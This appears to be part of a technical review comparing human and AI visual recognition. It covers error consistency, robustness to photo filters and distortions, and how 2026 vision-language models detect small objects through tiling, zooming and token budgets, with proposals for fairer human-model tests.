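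The cleanest test would vary only whether a model is trained on filtered pictures. Researchers could train one model on a web-scale collection after removing every filtered picture they can find, and a second on a collection of the same size that includes filtered pictures. The first model's accuracy on filtered pictures would come from generalisation, and any extra accuracy in the second would come from training on them. Automatic searches would miss mild filters, so the first model would still have been trained on some. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing a new filter and applying it to a known number of training pictures, which would also show how many examples a model needs.

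### Error consistency

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures how far their errors fall on the same images, beyond what chance predicts. If *a* and *b* are the two observers' accuracies, the share of images on which they should agree by chance, either both right or both wrong, is

*e* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

If *o* is the share on which they actually agree, their error consistency is

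*κ* = (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

A *κ* of 1 means two observers fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance predicts. Simple agreement is misleading because two observers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of the images, even if they never make the same mistake. If they never do, the observed agreement *o* is 0.90 and the agreement expected by chance *e* is 0.905, so *κ* is slightly below zero.

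For example, in the 2014 results, Karpathy was right on 94.9% of the 1,500 photographs and GoogLeNet on 93.2%, so *e* = 0.949 × 0.932 + 0.051 × 0.068 = 0.888. Both were right on 1,352 and both were wrong on 30, so *o* = 1,382/1,500 = 0.921. Their error consistency was therefore 0.033/0.112, or about 0.30. By chance they would have shared about five errors. About five of the 30 shared errors probably came from faulty labels, and without those the score is about 0.26.

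In the 2021 comparison, more accurate models made more human-like errors on the five image sets where people were ahead. On the 12 sets where the best models were ahead, including greyscale, low contrast and false colours, more robust models' errors were no more human-like. The best models have closed the accuracy gap on the distortions most like photo filters, but models still don't fail on the same pictures as people.

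The errors a network makes seem to depend more on its training images than on its architecture. Geirhos and colleagues compared an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with three other networks.

| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketches | Repainted | Edges | Silhouettes | Conflicting shape and texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, another CNN, trained on ImageNet | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| A small vision transformer trained on ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
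| The same ResNet-50 design, trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

Changing the training pictures made the errors differ more than switching to a transformer did, although the difference was tiny for silhouettes. The researchers suggest that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts.

On LAION-C, the error consistency between models and people was at most about 0.45. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the best models achieve their high accuracy using different methods from people. But only one person classified each distorted picture, so they couldn't calculate how consistent two people would be with each other. Without that figure, it is hard to say how low 0.45 is.

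### Whether models fail where people do

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared people with each other. They reanalysed the human answers from 2021 for 14 of the 17 sets, along with 31 models. They started from the problem that distortion settings have no common scale. A blur setting of 5 and a contrast of 5% could be equally hard for people, or one could be much harder than the other, so averaging over all settings can mix easy pictures with impossible ones.

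They therefore ranked the conditions by how much each lowered people's accuracy. They converted each accuracy *a* to ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which spreads out values close to 100%. Clear pictures averaged 2.14 on this scale, equivalent to 89.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The researchers subtracted that average from each converted accuracy and divided the result by that standard deviation. A filter that lowered people's accuracy to 70%, or 0.85 on the scale, would score (0.85 − 2.14)/0.28 = −4.6.

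A clustering method sorted the conditions into four groups, from clear or nearly clear pictures to ones where people were only guessing. Xu and colleagues left out the last group when they ranked the models, because observers who are guessing have no meaningful pattern of errors to compare.

People's accuracy varied less than the models' across types of distortion. This may be partly due to the method, because sorting conditions by human difficulty evens out human scores within each group. Comparing errors avoids this problem. People's errors matched other people's more than they matched those of almost any model, and no model came close to the level of agreement between people.

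The ranking of models depended on how strong the distortion was, but CLIP and BLIP, another model trained on images and text, were the most consistently human-like. With moderate distortion, CNNs made more human-like errors than vision transformers, although the transformers were often more accurate. With severe distortion, the order reversed. The errors of CNNs then had almost nothing in common with people's on blurred or noisy pictures, though CNNs remained competitive on low-contrast ones. Most of the 31 models were older, and in most of the sets only four people had seen each distorted picture. Testing newer models and more people could change the ranking.

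Caglar and colleagues studied how abruptly recognition breaks down, using much of the same human data. CLIP's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's, but its performance broke down more abruptly. Vision transformers were the only group of models that Caglar and colleagues could not distinguish from people in this respect. This is compatible with the transformers' low ranking under moderate distortion because the two studies measured different things, and a transformer can lose accuracy as gradually as a person does while failing on different pictures.

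### Filters and camera settings

Most of these distortions are artificial, and even greyscale and low contrast are only simple approximations of a photo filter. An app may fade the picture, tint the shadows and darken the corners at once. Camera settings can also destroy information that a filter would leave. If a photographer doubles the exposure, two neighbouring areas with values of 150 and 200 may both reach the maximum of 255, and the edge between them disappears. In a dark room, a long exposure blurs anything that moves, while a short one leaves the picture dark or noisy. ImageNet-C applies one distortion at a time, so a good score on it doesn't guarantee a good score on pictures that combine several.

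In *DistortBench*, Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar (2026) tested 18 newer vision-language models on a wider range of changes to colour and light. They altered 100 photographs with 27 distortions, including too much or too little saturation, brightening, darkening and changed contrast, at five strengths. The models had to choose the right distortion and its strength from four options.

The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, was right 61.9% of the time. Three people with experience in imaging answered 256 of the questions and averaged 60.2%. Their majority answer was right 65.7% of the time, with a confidence interval of 59.4% to 71.5%, so the best model may be as good as the group. GPT-5.4 scored 51.6% overall, rising from 38.4% on the mildest distortions to 72.9% on the strongest.

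These scores don't measure whether the models could recognise what was in the photographs. A model that ignored fading might name a dog equally well in the original and the faded copy, but it would fail a question about how faded the picture was. In four of five comparisons on this test, the version of a model that reasoned at length before answering did worse than the version that answered directly, though extra reasoning might still help with naming a hard-to-see object.

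Testing both people and models on Wu and colleagues' 20 Instagram filters would be a more direct test. Researchers could apply these filters, along with several new ones, to photographs taken after the models' training ended. People and current models would then name the objects in the original and filtered copies, with no person seeing both copies of the same photograph. The important measure is how much accuracy each group loses from original to filtered copies, since a model may start ahead simply because it can distinguish more dog breeds. Photographing the same scenes at different exposures would extend the test to camera settings whose effects no filter can undo.

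## Whether newer models have closed the gap on small objects

By 2022, the best classifiers made few small-object errors on ImageNet, but most ImageNet pictures are framed around the subject. When objects take up a tiny part of a large picture, the newest vision-language models still miss some that are clearly there, though far fewer than earlier models missed. It is harder to tell how far they trail people, because most tests compare models only with each other.

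### Small and large objects in ordinary photographs

Programs that locate objects have long done worse on small ones. COCO, an image dataset of everyday scenes, counts an object as small if it covers at most 1,024 pixels (32 × 32). SAM scored little more than half as high on these objects as on large ones.

Models from 2026 show a similar difference. Shi and colleagues tested three of them on 150 photographs from FSC-147, a collection for counting objects of one kind, and sorted the photographs into three groups by object size. Each model received an example of the object and had to return the centre of every instance. A point was correct if it fell within half an object's width of an instance that no other point had matched. The table gives F1, which combines recall (the share of objects found) with precision (the share of points that were correct).

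| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Small, enlarged and cut into four tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

Photographs of small objects were also more crowded, so the groups differed in more than size. The prompt also affected the scores. With an earlier prompt written for architectural drawings, GPT-5.6 scored only 0.40 even on large objects.

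CountGD, a network trained to count objects from an example, scored 0.90 over all 150 photographs, so the pictures contain enough detail to find most of the objects. But it scored only 0.10 on architectural drawings, where the targets are thin line figures among similar symbols. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.92 on those drawings when they were split into tiles.

These tasks differ from GoogLeNet's task in 2014, which was to name one of 1,000 classes. A model given an example of a symbol doesn't need to know the symbol's name, but it can recognise every instance and still lose marks for putting its points in the wrong places. Reading a printed code requires finer detail than naming an object. A question such as "What colour is the car?" indicates what to look for, which ImageNet never did.

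### Too few tokens for each object

Shi and colleagues attribute missed small objects to two causes. The first is that the object gets too few visual tokens, which they measure by its width in tokens, *S* = *ms*/*t*. One of their drawings is 11,236 by 7,698 pixels, with symbols 74 pixels wide. To fit it into 2,500 tokens of 32 by 32 pixels, a program has to shrink it to 0.172 of its width. Each symbol is then about 13 pixels wide, and

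*S* = 74 × 0.172 / 32 = 0.40.

Increasing *S* takes many more tokens because their number grows with the square of the width, so doubling a model's token limit makes each object only 41% wider. Showing the whole drawing at *S* = 1.5 would take at least 35,000 tokens, 14 times as many as before.

The required *S* varies by model. Shi and colleagues made test pictures with eight copies of a target symbol among three types of similar symbols, then scaled them to find the smallest *S* at which recall and precision both reached 90%. The last column gives that *S* in pixels, based on each model's token size in this test.

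| Model | Smallest *S* | 90% interval | Width of the symbol in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.76 | 0.58 to 1.63 | 24 |
| Gemini 4 | 0.29 | 0.21 to 0.38 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.79 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 | 0.57 | 0.44 to 0.60 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.63 | 0.51 to 0.73 | 18 |

Gemini 4 needs less than half the width that Gemini 3.8 does. Both turn the picture into about 1,090 tokens, so the improvement came from how the model processes its input, not from a larger token budget. Nine pixels is slightly less than the length of the ant in GoogLeNet's crop. Matching a symbol to an example is probably easier than naming an ant, but the result makes it less plausible that ten pixels are too few to recognise anything.

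### Too much to find in one request

The second cause is the amount a model has to search and report in a single request. Shi and colleagues increased the number of symbols from two to 96 while keeping each symbol the same size in tokens. Qwen3-VL's recall fell from 100% to 22%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 100% to 57%. The models stopped listing too early, placed points less precisely or reported similar symbols by mistake. They rarely ran out of space for their answers, since 335 of the 336 requests in this experiment ended normally.

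Models can also miss targets when there are few of them but a lot to search. When the researchers packed eight pieces of a drawing into one picture without shrinking them, GPT-5.6's recall fell from 77% to 47%, although half of the packed pictures had four targets or fewer. Clutter makes a small object harder to find even if its size stays the same, as it did for the CNNs that looked for a 3 among hundreds of other digits.

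Newer models can find more objects at once. With symbols 1.5 tokens wide, GPT-6.1 found essentially all of 324 targets, while GPT-5.6 found 29% and returned an empty list for half of the pictures. Claude Opus 5.5 found all of 196 targets in ten pictures and returned an empty list for the other two. Its average recall of 83% therefore doesn't show that it found either all the targets in a picture or none.

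### Cutting a picture into tiles

Tiling can help with both causes, because each tile shows a smaller area and can show it at higher magnification, but it can also lower recall. One common recipe rescales a drawing until its symbols are 44 pixels wide and then cuts it into tiles of 1,024 pixels. On the large drawing, this raises *S* from 0.40 to about 1.4. On a drawing of 2,489 by 1,301 pixels, the model would have received the symbols at *S* = 2.86 without tiling, so the recipe halves their width. GPT-5.4's recall on this drawing fell from 100% to 75%. Recall was lower in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and data where the recipe shrank symbols in this way.

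Shi and colleagues prove that splitting a picture into tiles can't lower expected recall if objects appear no smaller in the tiles than in the whole picture and neighbouring tiles overlap by the size of one object. The overlap is needed because a cut can go through an object, as happened to 9% to 19% of the targets when their pictures were divided into four without overlap. The proof also assumes that a model does no worse, on average, with more tokens per object or with less to search.

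Most of the data fit these assumptions, and all four clear exceptions involved OpenAI models that received larger pictures than in the standard tests. For example, GPT-5.6's F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.33 when it received full drawings in a high-resolution mode with reasoning, even though each symbol had more tokens. It often reported about the right number of symbols but put them in the wrong positions.

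The researchers turned the proof into a rule that enlarges the picture until each target is at least 1.5 tokens wide, then cuts it into the largest overlapping tiles that fit the model's budget. They sent about 187,000 requests to 12 models over the whole study, and they tested the rule against sending the whole picture on five of those models. The table gives recall, and an asterisk marks a gain whose 95% interval excludes zero.

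| Model | Drawings, whole | Drawings, tiled | Floor plans, whole | Floor plans, tiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97% | 100% | 63% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83% | 92% | 51% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 | 85% | 98%* | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 90%* | 25% | 43%* |
| Qwen3-VL | 37% | 56%* | 5% | 12%* |

GPT-6.1 already had a nearly perfect score on the drawings, so tiling could barely improve it. With tiling, Gemini 3.8 got most of what it had missed before. Tiling used 3.1 to 8.6 times as many tokens.

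Small size accounts for only some of the low scores on floor plans. Each picture combines several blocks from different plans, and the example symbol came from the first block. In the other blocks, 49% of instances differed in size from the example by more than 20%, compared with 14% in the first block. A person might also hesitate over some of these instances.

### An eye exam for vision-language models

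Vohra and Xu measured how much detail reaches a model with a test like an optician's letter chart. They printed random five-character codes on plain grey pictures that ranged from 1,024 by 768 to 8,000 by 6,000 pixels. The capital letters were 4 to 128 pixels tall. A thick red ring marked each code so the models didn't have to search for it. At most of the settings tested, each model saw 800 pictures. The readable size is the letter height at which a model reads half the codes without error.

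| Model and setting | Readable size, smallest picture | Readable size, largest picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 pixels | 14.4 pixels |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 pixels | 12.0 pixels |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, usual setting | 4.2 pixels | 13.2 pixels |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, setting that shrinks pictures | 4.2 pixels | 15.7 pixels |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 pixels | 15.1 pixels |

Image shrinking explains most of this for Claude. Its service reduces the largest picture to about 28% of its width, so a letter 12 pixels tall becomes little more than 3 pixels tall. Vohra and Xu also applied the stricter size limit of older Claude models, which cuts the number of pixels along each side by a factor of 1.74. If the loss of pixels were the only cause, the smallest readable size should grow by the same factor. It grew by a factor of 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet on the largest picture, but by only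 about 1.55 for both on the next largest.

Shrinking doesn't fully explain Qwen's results. Its readable size rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across three pictures that its service left at full size. The code had the same number of pixels and the same ring around it in each picture, but the empty grey background grew. This fits the idea that a larger picture is harder to process even if it loses no detail.

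Gemini also makes tokens harder to use as a measure. Its 3.8 Flash model could read letters 0.15 of a token tall on the smallest picture and 0.06 of a token tall on the largest. Each token therefore seems to hold more detail when the picture is large, so *S* may understate what the model can see.

A separate benchmark, FineSightBench, tests how small a pattern models can perceive in pictures of 448 by 448 pixels. Vohra and Xu point out that no service shrinks pictures of that size. The test is useful for measuring a model's own limit, but it doesn't show what happens to a small object in a photograph from a modern camera.

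### Questions about 601 large photographs

Vohra and Xu then used 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in real photographs. They took 191 questions about everyday scenes from V\*Bench, 150 from HR-Bench, and 260 about satellite and monitoring pictures from MME-RealWorld. The models could also answer that the picture didn't show enough detail, but that answer counted as wrong.

They sent each photograph either whole or as a reduced overview with up to nine overlapping tiles cut from the original. In a third method, the two-step zoom, the model first specified a region and then received it at higher magnification, along with the overview.

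| Model | Whole photograph | Up to nine tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6% | 70.5% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7% | 83.7% | 82.2% |

Tiles added 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points for Claude and Gemini. The two-step zoom did about as well with roughly 40% of the image tokens.

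The much larger gains for OpenAI's models come mostly from how rejected photographs were scored, rather than from better vision. At its default setting, OpenAI's service rejected 215 of the 601 photographs as too large, and Vohra and Xu counted each rejection as a wrong answer. GPT-6.1 Sol was right on 79.0% of the 386 accepted photographs. If it had done equally well on the rejected ones, tiles would have added about five points instead of 33. This estimate is rough because the rejected photographs were the largest and may have been harder.

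For Claude, the researchers could separate the photographs that the service shrank from those it kept at full size. On the 297 it shrank, tiles added 16.8 points for Haiku and 17.2 for Sonnet. On the 304 kept at full size, tiles still added 12.2 and 5.3 points, even though there were no lost pixels to restore. Vohra and Xu suggest that tiles help because a small object fills more of a tile than of the whole photograph. The model also sees the object twice, once in the overview and once in a tile, which may help by itself.

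When Claude missed a detail, it was confidently wrong far less often than Gemini. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model answered correctly with tiles but not with the whole photograph. Models from both vendors said they couldn't tell in about half of these cases. Most of Claude's other wrong answers came with low confidence, so confident errors made up only 5% to 9% of its cases, compared with 43% to 48% of Gemini's. A program can therefore send Claude the whole photograph first and add tiles only after an unsure answer, an approach that came within 1.4 points of always using tiles.

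### Enlarging the object or removing the background

A zoom usually makes the object larger and removes most of what surrounds it. In *HiDe*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that removing the surroundings is the important effect. They enlarged V\*Bench pictures without cropping them and found no reliable gain for two models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. On questions about several objects, enlarging sometimes lowered accuracy. When they kept the picture the same size and gradually masked everything except the relevant objects, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose steadily. Trimming the blank areas raised it further, while adding blank space lowered it.

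HiDe uses the model's attention to find the relevant regions and joins them into a compact picture that keeps their relative positions. Without further training, it raised InternVL3 8B's score on V\*Bench from 80.6% to 91.6%.

The masking experiment provides the control that the ImageNet zoom study lacked. But the researchers used the known positions of the objects to decide what to mask. The mask therefore indicated where the object was, so some of the gain may come from that hint rather than from less distraction. Enlarging a whole picture can help only if the model's token limit allows it to process the extra pixels.

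Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, also changed pictures without adding detail. They took 1,000 questions from five general benchmarks and either enlarged the pictures by 1.5 to 6 times or placed them on a larger white canvas. Some models improved slightly when the picture was enlarged 1.5 times and got worse at larger sizes, while others got worse with the first enlargement.

Adding white space on all sides of a picture lowered accuracy by at most 10%. Adding it in only one direction lowered accuracy by 5% to 18%, even though this adds fewer tokens. If extra blank tokens were the main problem, adding white space on all sides should have done more harm. Schild and de Melo attribute the larger loss to the picture's unusual proportions, which disrupt how models track position. They didn't choose their questions to be about small objects, so blank space could still matter more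 when the target is tiny.

Shi and colleagues separated the effects of removing content, enlarging the image and adding detail, using models that could request zooms on the 14 largest drawings. They first gave the model crops at the size of the overview, which only removed content. They then enlarged the same crops, and finally cut the crops from the full-size original, which added real detail. The photographs in the table are the FSC-147 pictures with small objects, which the researchers enlarged and then cut into tiles. The numbers are changes in F1, and an asterisk marks those whose 95% interval excludes zero.

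| Change | GPT-5.6, drawings | Claude Sonnet 5.5, drawings | GPT-5.6, photographs | Claude Sonnet 5.5, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less content, same size | −0.04 | +0.07 | +0.14* | +0.20* |
| Enlarged, no new detail | +0.11* | +0.06 | +0.09* | +0.08* |
| Detail from the original | +0.01 | +0.09* | not tested | not tested |

Neither larger crops nor having less to search explains all the results. On the drawings, GPT-5.6 gained from larger crops but not from having less to search. On crowded photographs, it gained more from having less to search than from larger crops. Liu and colleagues are right that removing background can matter a great deal, but their claim that enlarging hardly helps doesn't hold for every model and picture.

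GPT-5.6 gained from enlargement even when it added no new detail, so the smaller crop already contained the information and the problem was how the model processes small objects, not lost pixels. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained most clearly from the original pixels on the drawings, as expected if lost pixels were the problem.

### Models that choose where to zoom

In the zoom tests by Shi and colleagues, a model received an overview and could zoom in on up to 20 regions of the original. On the 14 largest drawings, GPT-5.6 reached an F1 of 0.97 this way, compared with 0.91 when given tiles and 0.89 when given the whole picture. Over the full set, it zoomed in an average of 11.4 times per drawing. On several drawings it first divided the whole sheet into a regular grid, which is ordinary tiling except that the model chose the tiles.

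Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 0.95 with far fewer zooms, about 2.6 per drawing, and didn't zoom at all on nine of the 20 smaller drawings. The advantage over tiles was statistically significant for GPT-5.6 but not for Claude.

Gemini 3.8 did much worse when it chose its own zooms, scoring 0.53 compared with 0.91 with tiles. It could still detect the symbols, since its count was within 10% of the correct number on 85% of all 34 drawings, compared with 76% with tiles. But only 64% of its points were close enough to a symbol to be correct. It often made mistakes when converting positions in each close-up to positions on the whole drawing. With tiles, an ordinary program does this conversion.

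### People and models on the same questions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared people with 15 models in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?*. Their benchmark, SOUBench, has 18,204 multiple-choice questions about objects of at most 1,024 pixels in driving, aerial and underwater pictures. People scored 82.5%, while the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 59.0%. Guessing would give 25%.

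The table gives the results for driving scenes.

| Task | People | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| List the kinds of small object | 76.2% | 44.8% |
| Count all small objects | 76.2% | 61.9% |
| Recognise a category | 90.5% | 61.1% |
| Choose an object's coordinates | 100% | 46.1% |
| Count one kind of object | 81.0% | 86.8% |
| Identify an object by its relative position | 85.7% | 66.3% |

The category task is closest to naming an object, and people led by 29 points. The coordinates task, which has the widest gap, may be misleading. Qwen2.5-VL, with 3 billion weights, scored 87.1% on it, while the newer and larger Qwen3-VL 8B scored 24.9%, no better than guessing. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at recognising objects. Models use different coordinate systems, so some probably recognised the object but couldn't match it to the coordinates in the answers. Without this task, the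 gap between people and GPT-5.2 on driving scenes shrinks from about 24 points to 18.

The counting tasks include only objects that cover at most 1,024 pixels, so a car of 1,000 pixels counts and one of 1,050 doesn't. People can't judge this reliably by eye, which may explain why they got about a quarter of the questions about all small objects wrong. On underwater pictures, they counted correctly 42.9% of the time, while GPT-5.2 scored 60.1%.

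Han and colleagues don't report how many people took part, how long they had or whether they could enlarge the pictures. The human percentages could be based on as few as 21 driving, 25 aerial and seven underwater questions per task, or 318 questions in all. If so, the underwater figure of 42.9% is three correct answers out of seven, which is too small a sample to show much. The overall lead is more reliable, since the sampling error on 318 questions is about four points either way.

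The comparison also includes no models released after 2025. Han and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, and they didn't test the models that did best in the more recent work on drawings. When they trained a small Qwen model further on 11,226 similar questions, its accuracy rose by only 0.8 to 1.7 points.

Any human advantage must be much smaller on V\*Bench. Liu and colleagues list scores of 66.0% for GPT-4o and 95.7% for OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that can zoom in on images while it reasons. o3 missed about eight of the 191 questions, so people with perfect scores would lead by only about four points. The lead could be larger on crowded drawings or satellite pictures, but the studies by Shi and colleagues and by Vohra and Xu tested only computer programs on these.

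### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A comparison between people and a model should first give both the same pixels. If a service shrinks a photograph before classifying it, some people should see the smaller copy and others the original, to separate the effect of lost pixels from the model's failures.

People and models also need the same freedom to zoom. One version of the test would allow a single view of the whole picture, and another, say, 20 close-ups. The researchers should offer close-ups of the smaller copy as well as the original, because enlarging the smaller copy gives another look without adding detail. The two kinds of picture and the two zoom rules make four conditions. People and models should be tested in all four, with no person seeing the same photograph twice.

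Time is harder to match between models and people. Shi and colleagues found that the median time to report eight targets ranged from about 3 to 18 seconds across models, but that includes waiting for the service and writing out the answer. An experiment could give one group of people the same number of seconds and another group unlimited time.

The test should use new photographs in which a small object has one clear name. All participants should get the same list of possible names and an option to say that the object is too small to identify. Some photographs should be cluttered and others should have almost no clutter, with the object at the same size in both. Researchers should also report rejected photographs separately, since a model never received them and they can't count as failures to recognize the object.
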